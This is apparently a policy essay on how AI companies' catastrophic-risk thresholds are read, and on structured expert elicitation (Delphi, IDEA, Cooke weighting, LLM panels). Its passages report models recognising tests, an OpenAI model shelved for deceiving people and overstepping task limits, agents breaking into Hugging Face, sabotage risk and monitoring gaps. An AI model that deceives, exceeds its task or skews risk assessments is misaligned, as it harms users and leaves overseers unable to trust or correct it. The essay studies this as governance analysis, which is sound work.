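A model that can help a chemistry graduate make a known toxin, but cannot help spread it, would probably cross OpenAI's threshold, because creating the threat is enough. It would not cross Anthropic's if "deploy" in the threshold means effective use, or Google's if few people would die. Meta would probably place it in the lower category it calls "high", for models that help towards a catastrophic scenario without making it possible.

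Another model might save an experienced virologist months of work on a dangerous pathogen but be useless to anyone without laboratory skills. Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds for novices would not apply. Meta's could apply if the virologist would have failed without the model, and whether Google's applied would depend on how well funded the virologist was. Two careful officials could therefore classify the same model differently if they used different companies' policies.

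In practice, companies' caution may matter more than the exact wording of their thresholds. Two months after Anthropic's decision, OpenAI applied its "High" safeguards to ChatGPT agent, also without definite evidence that the model had reached the threshold. If every company applies safeguards when it cannot rule out danger, small differences in wording matter less, though each company must still decide how much doubt justifies them.

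The frameworks differ more over hacking. OpenAI has a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI planned to release that met this threshold. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, but has no separate category for cyberattacks. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's highest level for hacking without crossing a threshold in any of the report's categories.

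### When tests could no longer rule out danger

By early 2026 Anthropic had the same difficulty with its threshold for AI research, which its policy set at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the automated tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to the model's technical report. None of them thought better tools could let the model replace such a researcher within three months.

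Even if those 16 had been a random sample, their unanimous answer would be compatible with about 17% of staff disagreeing, since a sample of that size would still be unanimous about 5% of the time (0.83<sup>16</sup>). They agreed on the yes-or-no question, but their estimates of how much the model raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%. They also worked for the company that wanted to release the model, and were asked for a forecast, which is harder to check than a test result.

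Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. With this approach, Anthropic did not have to settle whether each model had crossed the threshold.

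Anthropic had practised the format in October 2025 with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which concluded that the risk of misaligned actions contributing to a later catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was low, citing the limited capabilities of Claude Opus 4. METR (2026) was more critical of the Opus 4.6 report. It found some of the reasoning weak and thought the alignment tests might be less informative if the model had recognised them as tests.

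### What the 2026 policy changed

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which has sections on a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of goals, regular risk reports and recommendations for the whole industry. One appendix contains the safety levels, and another contains commitments that relate to competitors. The risk reports cover all the models the company has deployed and give its overall view of the danger, whereas the old policy mainly linked particular thresholds to particular safeguards.

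Anthropic attributed the change partly to the state of the science. Models did well enough on quick biology tests that the company could no longer make a strong case that they were safe, but the results did not show that they were dangerous. More capable models appeared before longer studies could finish. Anthropic also cited political resistance to regulation, and requirements at the higher safety levels that one company could hardly meet alone. Only the first explanation is about whether experts can write down what they know, since the others would apply even if the threshold were perfectly clear.

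Critics focused on the promises. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, objected that the new policy abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when Anthropic could not provide enough assurance about risk. In Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Earlier versions had always let Anthropic revise the policy, including when competitors did not make similar commitments, but readers could easily have missed how much this allowed.

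GovAI thought that, on balance, a company should be honest about its constraints rather than keep commitments it would not follow in practice. It also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and noted that the new reports still relied largely on what Anthropic chose to disclose.

Anthropic had to clarify the new wording almost immediately. Version 3.0 referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers. If half of progress comes from researchers' work and half from growth in computing power, doubling researchers' productivity would raise the rate of progress to only 1.5 times its previous level. The same model could therefore cross the threshold on one reading but not the other. Version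 3.1, issued in April, specified the rate of progress. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, was the fifth version in under five months.

Even with a clearer definition, the measurement remained uncertain. In August Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of Anthropic's report gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". An official could not tell from such an uncertain estimate whether the speedup was above or below 2.

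METR rated the catastrophic risk from the July models low even though they might have crossed the early warning threshold, so that threshold did not settle the question of danger either. Earlier in the year, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was "very low".

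### One verdict for different reasons

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent commentary, notes that in August Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The rating depends on eight main claims about what the models can do (for example, that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities), what they are disposed to do, and whether monitoring and other safeguards would prevent harm. Anthropic lists weaknesses in its own case, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes and that their abilities may change suddenly with scale.

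Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

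An invented example shows why the difference matters. Suppose two reviewers each multiply three probabilities to estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

| Main reason for confidence | Model is badly misaligned | It could cause a catastrophe if it tried | Nobody stops it | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training and safeguards | 2% | 20% | 25% | 0.1% |
| Limited capabilities | 20% | 1% | 50% | 0.1% |

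Both would call the risk low, and a study of reviewer agreement would count this as a match. But if a more capable model had a 50% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe if it tried, and nothing else changed, their estimates would differ. The reviewer who trusts alignment training and safeguards would estimate a risk of 0.25%, and the reviewer who relied on limited capabilities would estimate 5%, twenty times as much. A regulator who recorded only their verdicts on the current model would not anticipate this disagreement.

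METR's agreement is also weaker evidence than a separate investigation would be. Jurkovic and colleagues worked solely from Anthropic's internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing and the conclusions did not change during Anthropic's review. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

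Anthropic has found that its own safeguards can fail unnoticed. In its August report, the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, and it retrospectively worsened its rating for known chemical and biological weapons. A procedure that recorded only whether the required safeguards were in place could have given the wrong result throughout that time.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

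In 2026, OpenAI used a written threshold and a less clearly defined standard in its decisions about two models. In August the company said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this prompted OpenAI to expand safety testing and pause internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI later concluded that the model did meet the threshold, but still launched it in September with stronger protections.

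A few weeks later OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did badly on alignment tests, deceiving people more readily and overstepping the limits of its tasks more often than earlier models had (Jackson 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*).

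Some evidence suggests that a written criterion was involved in the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks and strengthened its alignment thresholds. It held back certain larger training runs for longer, and restarted one on 28 August after the run met new safety and security requirements. OpenAI also describes an alignment evaluation that could block a model from internal use. So before it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the company already had tests that could stop a model.

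That doesn't show that a test score decided the release. "Didn't quite meet the bar" could describe a model that missed a number fixed in advance, or one whose results worried the people reading them. Jain's comparison with earlier models suggests a third possibility, a rule that each model must be no more deceptive than its predecessor. Officials could apply such a rule consistently if the tests stayed the same, but an unsafe model could pass if its predecessor was also unsafe. Most likely, tests identified the problem and people decided how much it mattered. Outsiders could check this if OpenAI published the bar, the date it was set and the model's scores.

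The case also shows the limits of a framework organised around dangerous abilities. OpenAI's 2025 framework set its main thresholds for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. A tendency to deceive is a disposition rather than an ability, so a model could become more deceptive without crossing any of them. The decision probably tracked danger better than those thresholds alone would have. Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that a private company should not be the one to decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public.

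### Discretion or open argument

One reading of this record is that commercial pressure led companies to replace written thresholds with their own discretion. Anthropic narrowed a security requirement just before having to meet it, and dropped commitments to stop as its models approached the higher thresholds. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, thinks competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because it would lose too much by falling behind. A company under that pressure has a reason to interpret unclear evidence in its own favour, and it can also rewrite the threshold.

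But discretion did not always favour release. Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards even though one of its own cut-offs would have let the model pass, and OpenAI cancelled a launch planned for October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that people had expected a major improvement over a model already on sale. Commercial pressure doesn't easily explain either decision, but the same discretion also allows a company to release a model.

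On the other reading, written argument suits an immature science better than a fixed threshold. Because a risk report shows the reasoning and not just a yes or no, METR could accept Anthropic's conclusion while rejecting much of the support for it. It can also be good practice to revise a definition that no longer matches the danger. That is a reasonable defence of the May 2026 change to the weapons threshold, which Anthropic made to follow "the threat model of concern" more closely.

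This defence depends on outsiders seeing the evidence in time to respond. METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report appeared five weeks after the model's release. METR's October review covered models from 15 July, 97 days earlier. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about three quarters in 97 days. Since April, Anthropic's policy has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance, to request external reviews. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not used this power when the August report came out.

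The commercial reading explains the loss of binding commitments better than it explains how individual models were classified. Anthropic did have difficulty ruling out that its models had crossed its thresholds, and METR also struggled to find tests that set an upper limit on what the models could do. Unclear evidence is a reason to be less certain about when to stop, but it does not by itself justify removing a promise to stop. Anthropic could have kept the promise and let an outside reviewer decide whether its argument was good enough.

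A regulator could make such arguments more useful by requiring each one to state when its conclusion would no longer hold. If a model is safe mainly because it cannot yet sustain a covert attack, the developer would have to name a test result that would undermine this claim, and the rating would not carry over to a later model that reached that result. Specialists would still choose the test and the score, but before anyone knew how the next model had performed.

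## Structured expert elicitation

Compute thresholds, benchmark cut-offs and company frameworks all depend on experts, usually without fixed rules for consulting them. Structured expert elicitation supplies those rules in a written protocol, which sets who takes part, what they estimate, when they see one another's answers, and how an analyst combines their estimates into one number. An official can then compare that number with a legal limit as easily as they could compare a compute figure, though a second panel might have produced a different number.

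### Three protocols

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, describe the usual steps:

1. Experts receive the same briefing and separately give estimates with written reasons.
2. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of where they agree and disagree, including the reasons behind outlying answers.
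3. The experts revise their estimates.
4. The facilitator repeats steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

Anonymity makes it easier for experts to disagree with a famous colleague, but their estimates can converge without becoming more accurate. In an early RAND study, which Dalkey and Helmer published in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cripple American arms production. The highest estimate was about a hundred times the lowest at first and about twice the lowest by the end, but nobody could check whether the final estimates were more accurate.

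IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified Delphi that does not aim for consensus. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use it as follows:

1. Each expert studies the evidence and gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a percentage confidence that the truth lies between them.
2. The experts discuss their answers, mainly to share evidence and clear up differences over what the question means.
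3. Each expert gives a second set of answers.
4. An analyst combines the second answers mathematically.

Asking experts how confident they are in their ranges lets the analyst convert all the ranges to the same confidence level. Suppose an expert's best guess is 5%, and the expert is 60% confident that the true value is between 2% and 10%. One common method widens the range to 90% confidence by multiplying the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/60, which gives 0.5% to 12.5%.

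Delphi and IDEA usually count every expert equally. The mathematician Roger Cooke proposed testing the experts first, in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). His "classical model" has these steps:

1. The analyst collects ten or more calibration questions from the experts' field, with answers that the analyst knows or will soon learn but the experts do not know.
2. For each question, an expert gives three values, which the truth should fall below 5%, 50% and 95% of the time. These create four bands that should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers.
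3. The analyst scores each expert's calibration (how closely the true answers match those percentages) and informativeness (how narrow the expert's ranges are).
4. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight, and gives no weight to anyone whose calibration is below a cut-off.
5. The analyst uses these weights to average the experts' answers to the questions that matter.

In symbols:

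calibration C = P(χ²<sub>3</sub> ≥ 2N × Σ s<sub>i</sub> ln(s<sub>i</sub>/p<sub>i</sub>))

informativeness K = average over the questions of Σ p<sub>i</sub> ln(p<sub>i</sub>/r<sub>i</sub>)

weight = C × K if C ≥ α, otherwise 0

N is the number of calibration questions, p<sub>i</sub> is the share of answers that should fall in band i, and s<sub>i</sub> is the share that did. r<sub>i</sub> is the fraction of the plausible range that the band covers, and α is the cut-off. χ²<sub>3</sub> is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom, so C is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. The analyst then scales the weights to add up to 1.

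Suppose two experts each answer ten questions on a scale from 0 to 100. The cautious one answers every question with 10, 50 and 90, and the confident one with 40, 50 and 60.

| Expert | True answers in each band | Calibration | Informativeness | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.04 | 94% |
| Confident | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.15 | 6% |

The confident expert's answers are about 30 times as informative, but the truth lay outside their 5% to 95% range six times in ten instead of one in ten. With a cut-off of 0.05, that expert would have no influence.

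Colson and Cooke (2017) tested the method on 33 past studies by calculating weights from 80% of the calibration questions and applying them to the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 studies on a score that combines calibration and informativeness. If the methods were equally good, a result that lopsided would occur about one time in 1,000. However, the performance-weighted panels were less well calibrated on the held-out questions than the equally weighted ones, and scored higher because their ranges were much narrower. A regulator who mainly fears being surprised by a dangerous model might reasonably prefer the wider ranges.

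In 2008, Robert Clemen tested performance weights by holding out one question at a time and found no dependable advantage. Cooke objected that this test is biased, because leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight just when the panel has to predict the answer. Holding out more questions at once is an alternative, but it leaves fewer for calculating the weights. The dispute matters for AI because a regulator might struggle to find even ten good questions.

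### How the pooling rule can decide the outcome

Suppose three experts put the probability of a serious AI-enabled attack at 0.02, 0.05 and 0.20, and the law sets a limit of 0.07.

| Pooling rule | Result | Over the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.09 | Yes |
| Geometric mean | 0.058 | No |
| Median | 0.05 | No |
| Weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 | 0.152 | Yes |
| Weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.044 | No |

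The geometric mean is the cube root of the product of the three numbers. Officials using different rules would reach opposite decisions from the same answers.

The arithmetic mean makes sense if each expert has a different theory of how attacks happen and each theory is equally likely to be right. The geometric mean makes more sense if all three experts are estimating the same quantity and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. An expert determined to change the result could raise the arithmetic mean with a very high answer or lower the geometric mean with a very low one. If the most worried expert answered 0.50 instead of 0.20, the arithmetic mean would rise from 0.09 to 0.19. If the least worried answered 0.0002 instead of 0.02, the geometric mean would fall from 0.058 to 0.013, and an answer of zero would make it zero whatever the others answered.

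Regulators should choose the rule for combining experts' estimates before they see any of them. The choice is partly about values, because a rule that lets one worried expert push the result over the limit will stop more of the dangerous models but also more of the safe ones.

### Nuclear regulation

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used formal elicitation for decades because severe reactor accidents are too rare to estimate by counting them. Its report *Severe Accident Risks* (NUREG-1150, 1990) assessed five power plants. Lorenz and Fritz note that the work took several years and required estimates of hundreds of parameters. The Commission redesigned the process after reviewers criticised a 1987 draft's use of experts. Experts received training in probability, prepared their own analyses, discussed them, and then gave their estimates separately to a specialist interviewer. The analysts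 averaged the estimates with equal weights.

NUREG-1150 did not put each question to two independent panels, so it gives little evidence of whether another panel would have agreed. Two 1980s studies of earthquake hazard come closer to testing this. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, working for the Commission, and the Electric Power Research Institute, working for the industry, each used experts to estimate the hazard at nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States. Their median estimates were fairly close, but Livermore's mean estimates were much higher, at some sites roughly ten times as high.

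Part of the gap came from one of Livermore's five ground-motion experts, whose model predicted much stronger shaking than the others' models. Livermore published results with and without him. Medians are less sensitive to one extreme view, so the two studies looked consistent or contradictory depending on which summary statistic a reader used. The studies also had different methods and sponsors, so comparing them cannot show how closely two panels would agree using the same protocol.

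The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee examined the discrepancy and concluded in 1997 that the main pitfalls in such studies were procedural rather than technical. Its guidance defines four levels of study, with more elaborate procedures for more important decisions. At the higher levels, each expert has a defined role, and the experts challenge one another's models in workshops and document their reasons. Independent reviewers follow the work throughout. The aim is to represent the centre, body and range of technically defensible views. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the Commission asked plant operators to reassess their earthquake hazards using studies that followed this guidance.

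Under this guidance, an integrator or a team of integrators takes responsibility for representing the range of views, and may depart from equal weights rather than follow a fixed formula. This discretion protects the result from one eccentric answer but makes it depend on the integrator's judgment. Earthquake specialists can check their models against long records of smaller earthquakes, while AI specialists have nothing comparable for catastrophes.

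### From benchmark scores to cyber risk

The research group SaferAI has tried to connect AI test results to estimates of harm. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot that used the IDEA protocol in a two-hour online workshop. The researchers told cybersecurity experts that a criminal group trying to create malware without AI would succeed 25% of the time. They then asked how likely the group would be to succeed with a model that could solve a given hacking challenge but nothing harder.

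The experts considered five challenges, which the fastest human teams had solved in between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours. For each challenge, they had seven and a half minutes to read the material and make an estimate, five minutes to discuss it, and two and a half minutes to revise their estimate. They thought that the models of the time would raise the chance of success to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest challenges would raise it to between 40% and 65%.

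The organisers had divided the experts into two groups and given both the same materials and procedure, but the groups came to disagree. Group A thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that solved difficult challenges would help them a great deal. Group B thought the challenges were too tidy to be a good guide to real malware, which involves many connected problems. Lorenz and Fritz calculate that the two groups' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. That is a poor result for reliability, though each group had only a few members and very little time.

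The published estimates also show the pooling problem. The five final answers for the fourth challenge were 60%, 55%, 60%, 33% and 33%. Their median, 55%, is above a limit of 50%, but their mean, 48.2%, is below it. The two differ because the small panel split into two camps, and one more member could have changed the median considerably.

Some of the variation came from ambiguity in the question. Participants asked what defences the company had, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the challenge every time or only once. One expert lowered their estimate for the easiest challenge from 75% to 30% after discussion. Murray and colleagues excluded two people's responses because later conversations confirmed that they had misread the question. The exclusions may have been justified, but a regulator would need to test participants' understanding before they gave estimates,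 so that it could not later dismiss inconvenient answers as misreadings.

In December 2025, SaferAI published a fuller method, which Murray, Barrett and colleagues set out in six steps:

1. Choose scenarios that represent the main ways in which harm could occur.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does.
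3. Estimate these quantities for a world in which AI gives attackers no meaningful help.
4. Choose benchmarks or other measurements that relate to each quantity.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if a model could solve increasingly difficult benchmark tasks.
6. Simulate many combinations of the experts' answers to obtain a range for the total annual damage.

The companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. These nine considered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, and estimated ten quantities at each of five levels of AI ability. Each expert had to give 50 best guesses, with bounds, confidence levels and reasons, and then revise them after a workshop.

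The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers and the amount of damage than about probabilities, which cannot exceed 100%. Their disagreement about those quantities grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. One expert gave an estimate one-third of the no-AI baseline, apparently ignoring the baseline. Another gave the same answer at every level of AI ability.

The researchers tested whether experts who disagreed with the group admitted more uncertainty by correlating the width of each expert's ranges with the distance between the expert's best guess and the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. A narrow range therefore meant different things from different experts, the kind of problem that Cooke's calibration questions can detect. The study did not include such questions, and the researchers advise against using its exact numbers for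 decisions.

Breaking a risk into parts makes disagreements easier to find, but errors in the parts multiply. If one panel's figures for attackers, attempts and damage are each 70% lower than another's, its total is only 2.7% of the other's (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). The parts also tend to be correlated, since an AI model that writes better malware is probably better at hiding it too. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, points out that most current risk models nevertheless assume the parts are independent. Without that assumption, someone would have to estimate how each pair of parts is related, and a risk model with ten parts has 45 pairs.

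### Forecasts of biological risk

Biology offers a rare chance to compare elicited forecasts with results. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters. The median expert estimated a 0.3% chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

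Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so in April 2025. An official with a limit of 1% would have accepted the headline risk estimate of 0.3%, but not the 1.5% that the experts estimated if AI reached that level. Asking for the risk at a given test result was more useful than asking for the overall risk, because the overall estimate included a mistaken forecast of AI progress.

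The conditional answer may have been wrong too. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, later asked 77 forecasters how likely a similar event was, an outbreak in 2028 that caused at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The test result was public by then, but the median was still 0.3%. The two panels had different members, and companies had added safeguards in the meantime. The earlier experts had thought that safeguards combined with screening of DNA orders would reduce the risk to 0.4%. Even so, experts may react less to an event when it happens than they said they would when it was hypothetical.

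The same 77 people also predicted the results of a laboratory trial. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete biology tasks related to building a virus, and randomly assigned some of them to use AI models as well as the internet.

| | Success with internet only | Success with AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
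| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two actual results was not statistically significant. In 2025, forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on a written test of laboratory problems and overestimated how much it would help beginners at the bench. The virologists, who knew the work best, predicted the trial's results least accurately, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for beginners. The groups were small, and the differences between them could be due to chance.

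Before the results came out, the middle half of the forecasters' estimates of outbreak risk ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the results and one another's forecasts. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%, but the range became much narrower. The forecasters may have converged partly because of the new evidence and partly because they moved towards the group, but there is no way to tell from the survey how much each contributed.

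*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reports closer agreement. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed its estimates of deaths from epidemics caused by lone attackers and gave similar medians, with high uncertainty. But reviewers who have just read an estimate may anchor on it.

These problems remain even with a much larger panel. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a three-round Delphi with 272 experts in late 2025. Assuming no new measures against AI risks, the experts gave 18 of 24 types of risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. A catastrophic outcome could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something intangible such as democracy. Two experts who agreed about AI could therefore give very different answers if one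 was thinking about deaths and the other about money. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to these definitions could move individual risks across the 10% line.

The average estimate for dangerous AI capabilities was 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. The interval describes uncertainty about the average opinion of such experts. Recruiting another thousand experts would narrow it but would not correct a mistake they all shared.

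### Panels of language models

Human panels are slow and expensive, so several researchers have tried replacing the experts with language models. Lorenz and Fritz gave five copies of a model different expert roles, such as malware analyst or compliance officer, and made another copy the facilitator. In their strongest results, estimates from panels that used GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true values.

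The "truth" in that comparison is a set of benchmark scores. The researchers hid one AI agent's score on a hacking benchmark, showed the panel the other agents' scores, and asked it to predict the missing one. The average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points. This is good evidence that models can estimate an agent's score on a known test, but not that they can estimate how much damage the agent would do.

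The panels also relied heavily on knowing which agents they were judging. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and the benchmarks, the correlation on two of the benchmarks became negative (−0.22 and −0.40). On one benchmark, the largest errors came when the hidden agent was better than all the others, which is usually the situation a regulator faces with a new frontier model.

For estimates of real harm, the researchers could compare the model panels only with human ones. On the malware questions from SaferAI's pilot, GPT-5.1 differed from Group A by 5.0 points on average, much less than the 16.6 points between the two human groups. It must therefore have differed from Group B by at least 11.6 points (16.6 − 5.0) on average. Nobody knows which group was right, so the result shows only that GPT-5.1's estimates resembled those of one group.

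On the ransomware scenario, SaferAI's simulated experts, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave probability estimates within 6% of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the estimated increase in total risk was sometimes less than a tenth as large. Murray and colleagues used simulated experts for all the other scenarios, with one human expert checking the results. In two of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was lower with AI than without it. The researchers attribute this partly to the simulated experts' narrow ranges, which left out some extreme outcomes in the baseline.

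Model panels are probably also less diverse than they look, with five roles on one model being closer to one expert than to five. In Lorenz and Fritz's ransomware test, different roles played by the same model differed by only 2.4 percentage points at first and by 0.5 after the facilitator's summary, while the same role played by different models differed by 4.8 points and then 4.4.

Using models from several companies helps, but perhaps not much. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared the forecasts of three older models on 568 questions with known answers and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro cites a typical figure of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. If every pair of forecasters has the same error correlation ρ, the average of n forecasts is as accurate as this number of independent ones:

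n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five models whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 are about as informative as 1.2 independent forecasters, and five people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are about as informative as 2.8. But the 0.77 overstates how much bias the models share, because some of the error comes from the unpredictability of the events. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have identical errors even if neither was biased.

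Asking AI models to judge the danger of AI is also circular. Jackson and colleagues worry that more capable models may recognise that they are taking part in a risk assessment and give distorted answers. A regulator could not easily detect such distortion on questions without known answers.

Model panels may be more useful for preparing a human study. In the ransomware test, the briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. Most of the simulated experts multiplied the two and started from $165,000, although the question was about the size of the payment itself. The researchers noticed this in the models' written reasoning, reworded the question, and ran it again. Discovering the ambiguity only after nine busy specialists had answered would have delayed the study by weeks.

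### What a regulator could fix in advance

A regulator could write most of an elicitation procedure before seeing the model in question.

| Choice | What the regulator can fix | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Fields to cover, panel size and rules on conflicts of interest | Who counts as an expert, and who agrees to take part |
| Questions | The exact event, period, attackers and defences, after a trial run | Which routes to harm matter most |
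| Calibration test | The questions, the scoring and the cut-off | Whether skill on these questions carries over to catastrophes |
| Pooling | The formula, and when to exclude an answer | How to weigh missed dangers against false alarms when choosing the formula |
| Updating | Events that require a new panel | Whether other changes have made the old estimates obsolete |

Selecting a panel is hard because few people understand both AI and a field such as virology, and most of them may decline. Only 9 of the 43 experts SaferAI approached for the ransomware study took part. If the people who worry most about AI are also the most willing to spend a month on a panel, two panels recruited under the same rules could both be unrepresentative in the same way. Drawing names at random from a list and paying participants properly would help.

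No question about a rare AI catastrophe has a known answer, but Cooke's method needs only related questions with known answers, and a regulator could take these from unpublished laboratory trials or hacking tests. The choice of questions may determine whose judgments get the most weight. Superforecasters predicted the results of Active Site's trial better than experts did, but in the 2022 persuasion tournament they underestimated AI progress more than the experts. Questions about laboratory work would therefore favour superforecasters, while questions about AI benchmarks would favour experts.

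Weighting experts by performance might change the final estimate only modestly. The 15 people who best predicted Active Site's results gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for everyone. A regulator could calculate the estimate with and without performance weights, and treat the case as unresolved if the two results fall on opposite sides of the limit.

Weighting experts' judgments cannot correct an error that the whole panel shares, such as expecting AI to match top virologists only after 2030. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of a risk model against experiments even when nobody can check the whole. Active Site's trial tested one step and showed that forecasters had overestimated how much AI would help novices. A regulator could require such a trial for the step that contributes most to the final estimate. Such a trial would still miss any route to harm that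 nobody on the panel had thought of, which is why some workshop participants regarded many current risk estimates as lower bounds.

The most practical objection to structured elicitation is that it is slow. A three-round Delphi usually takes three to four months, according to Lorenz and Fritz, and SaferAI's method takes each expert up to a month of part-time work per scenario. A regulator that convened a panel for every new model would often finish after the model's successor had come out.

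SaferAI's method partly avoids this by asking experts in advance how much risk each level of test performance would indicate. When a new model arrives, an official runs the tests and looks up the corresponding risk. But this turns the elicitation into a benchmark trigger, with all the difficulties of measuring a model's ability, and the lookup table can go out of date. Workshop participants generally thought that new evidence, such as a much more capable model or a new kind of attack, should prompt a revision, and that a fixed schedule was not enough.

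The two biology surveys suggest caution about such tables, since the later panel gave a lower estimate than the earlier one had predicted. A regulator could use the prepared estimate to impose temporary safeguards as soon as a model reached the relevant score, then ask a panel to reconsider the estimate before making the safeguards permanent.

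## Laws that leave the decision to a panel or an official

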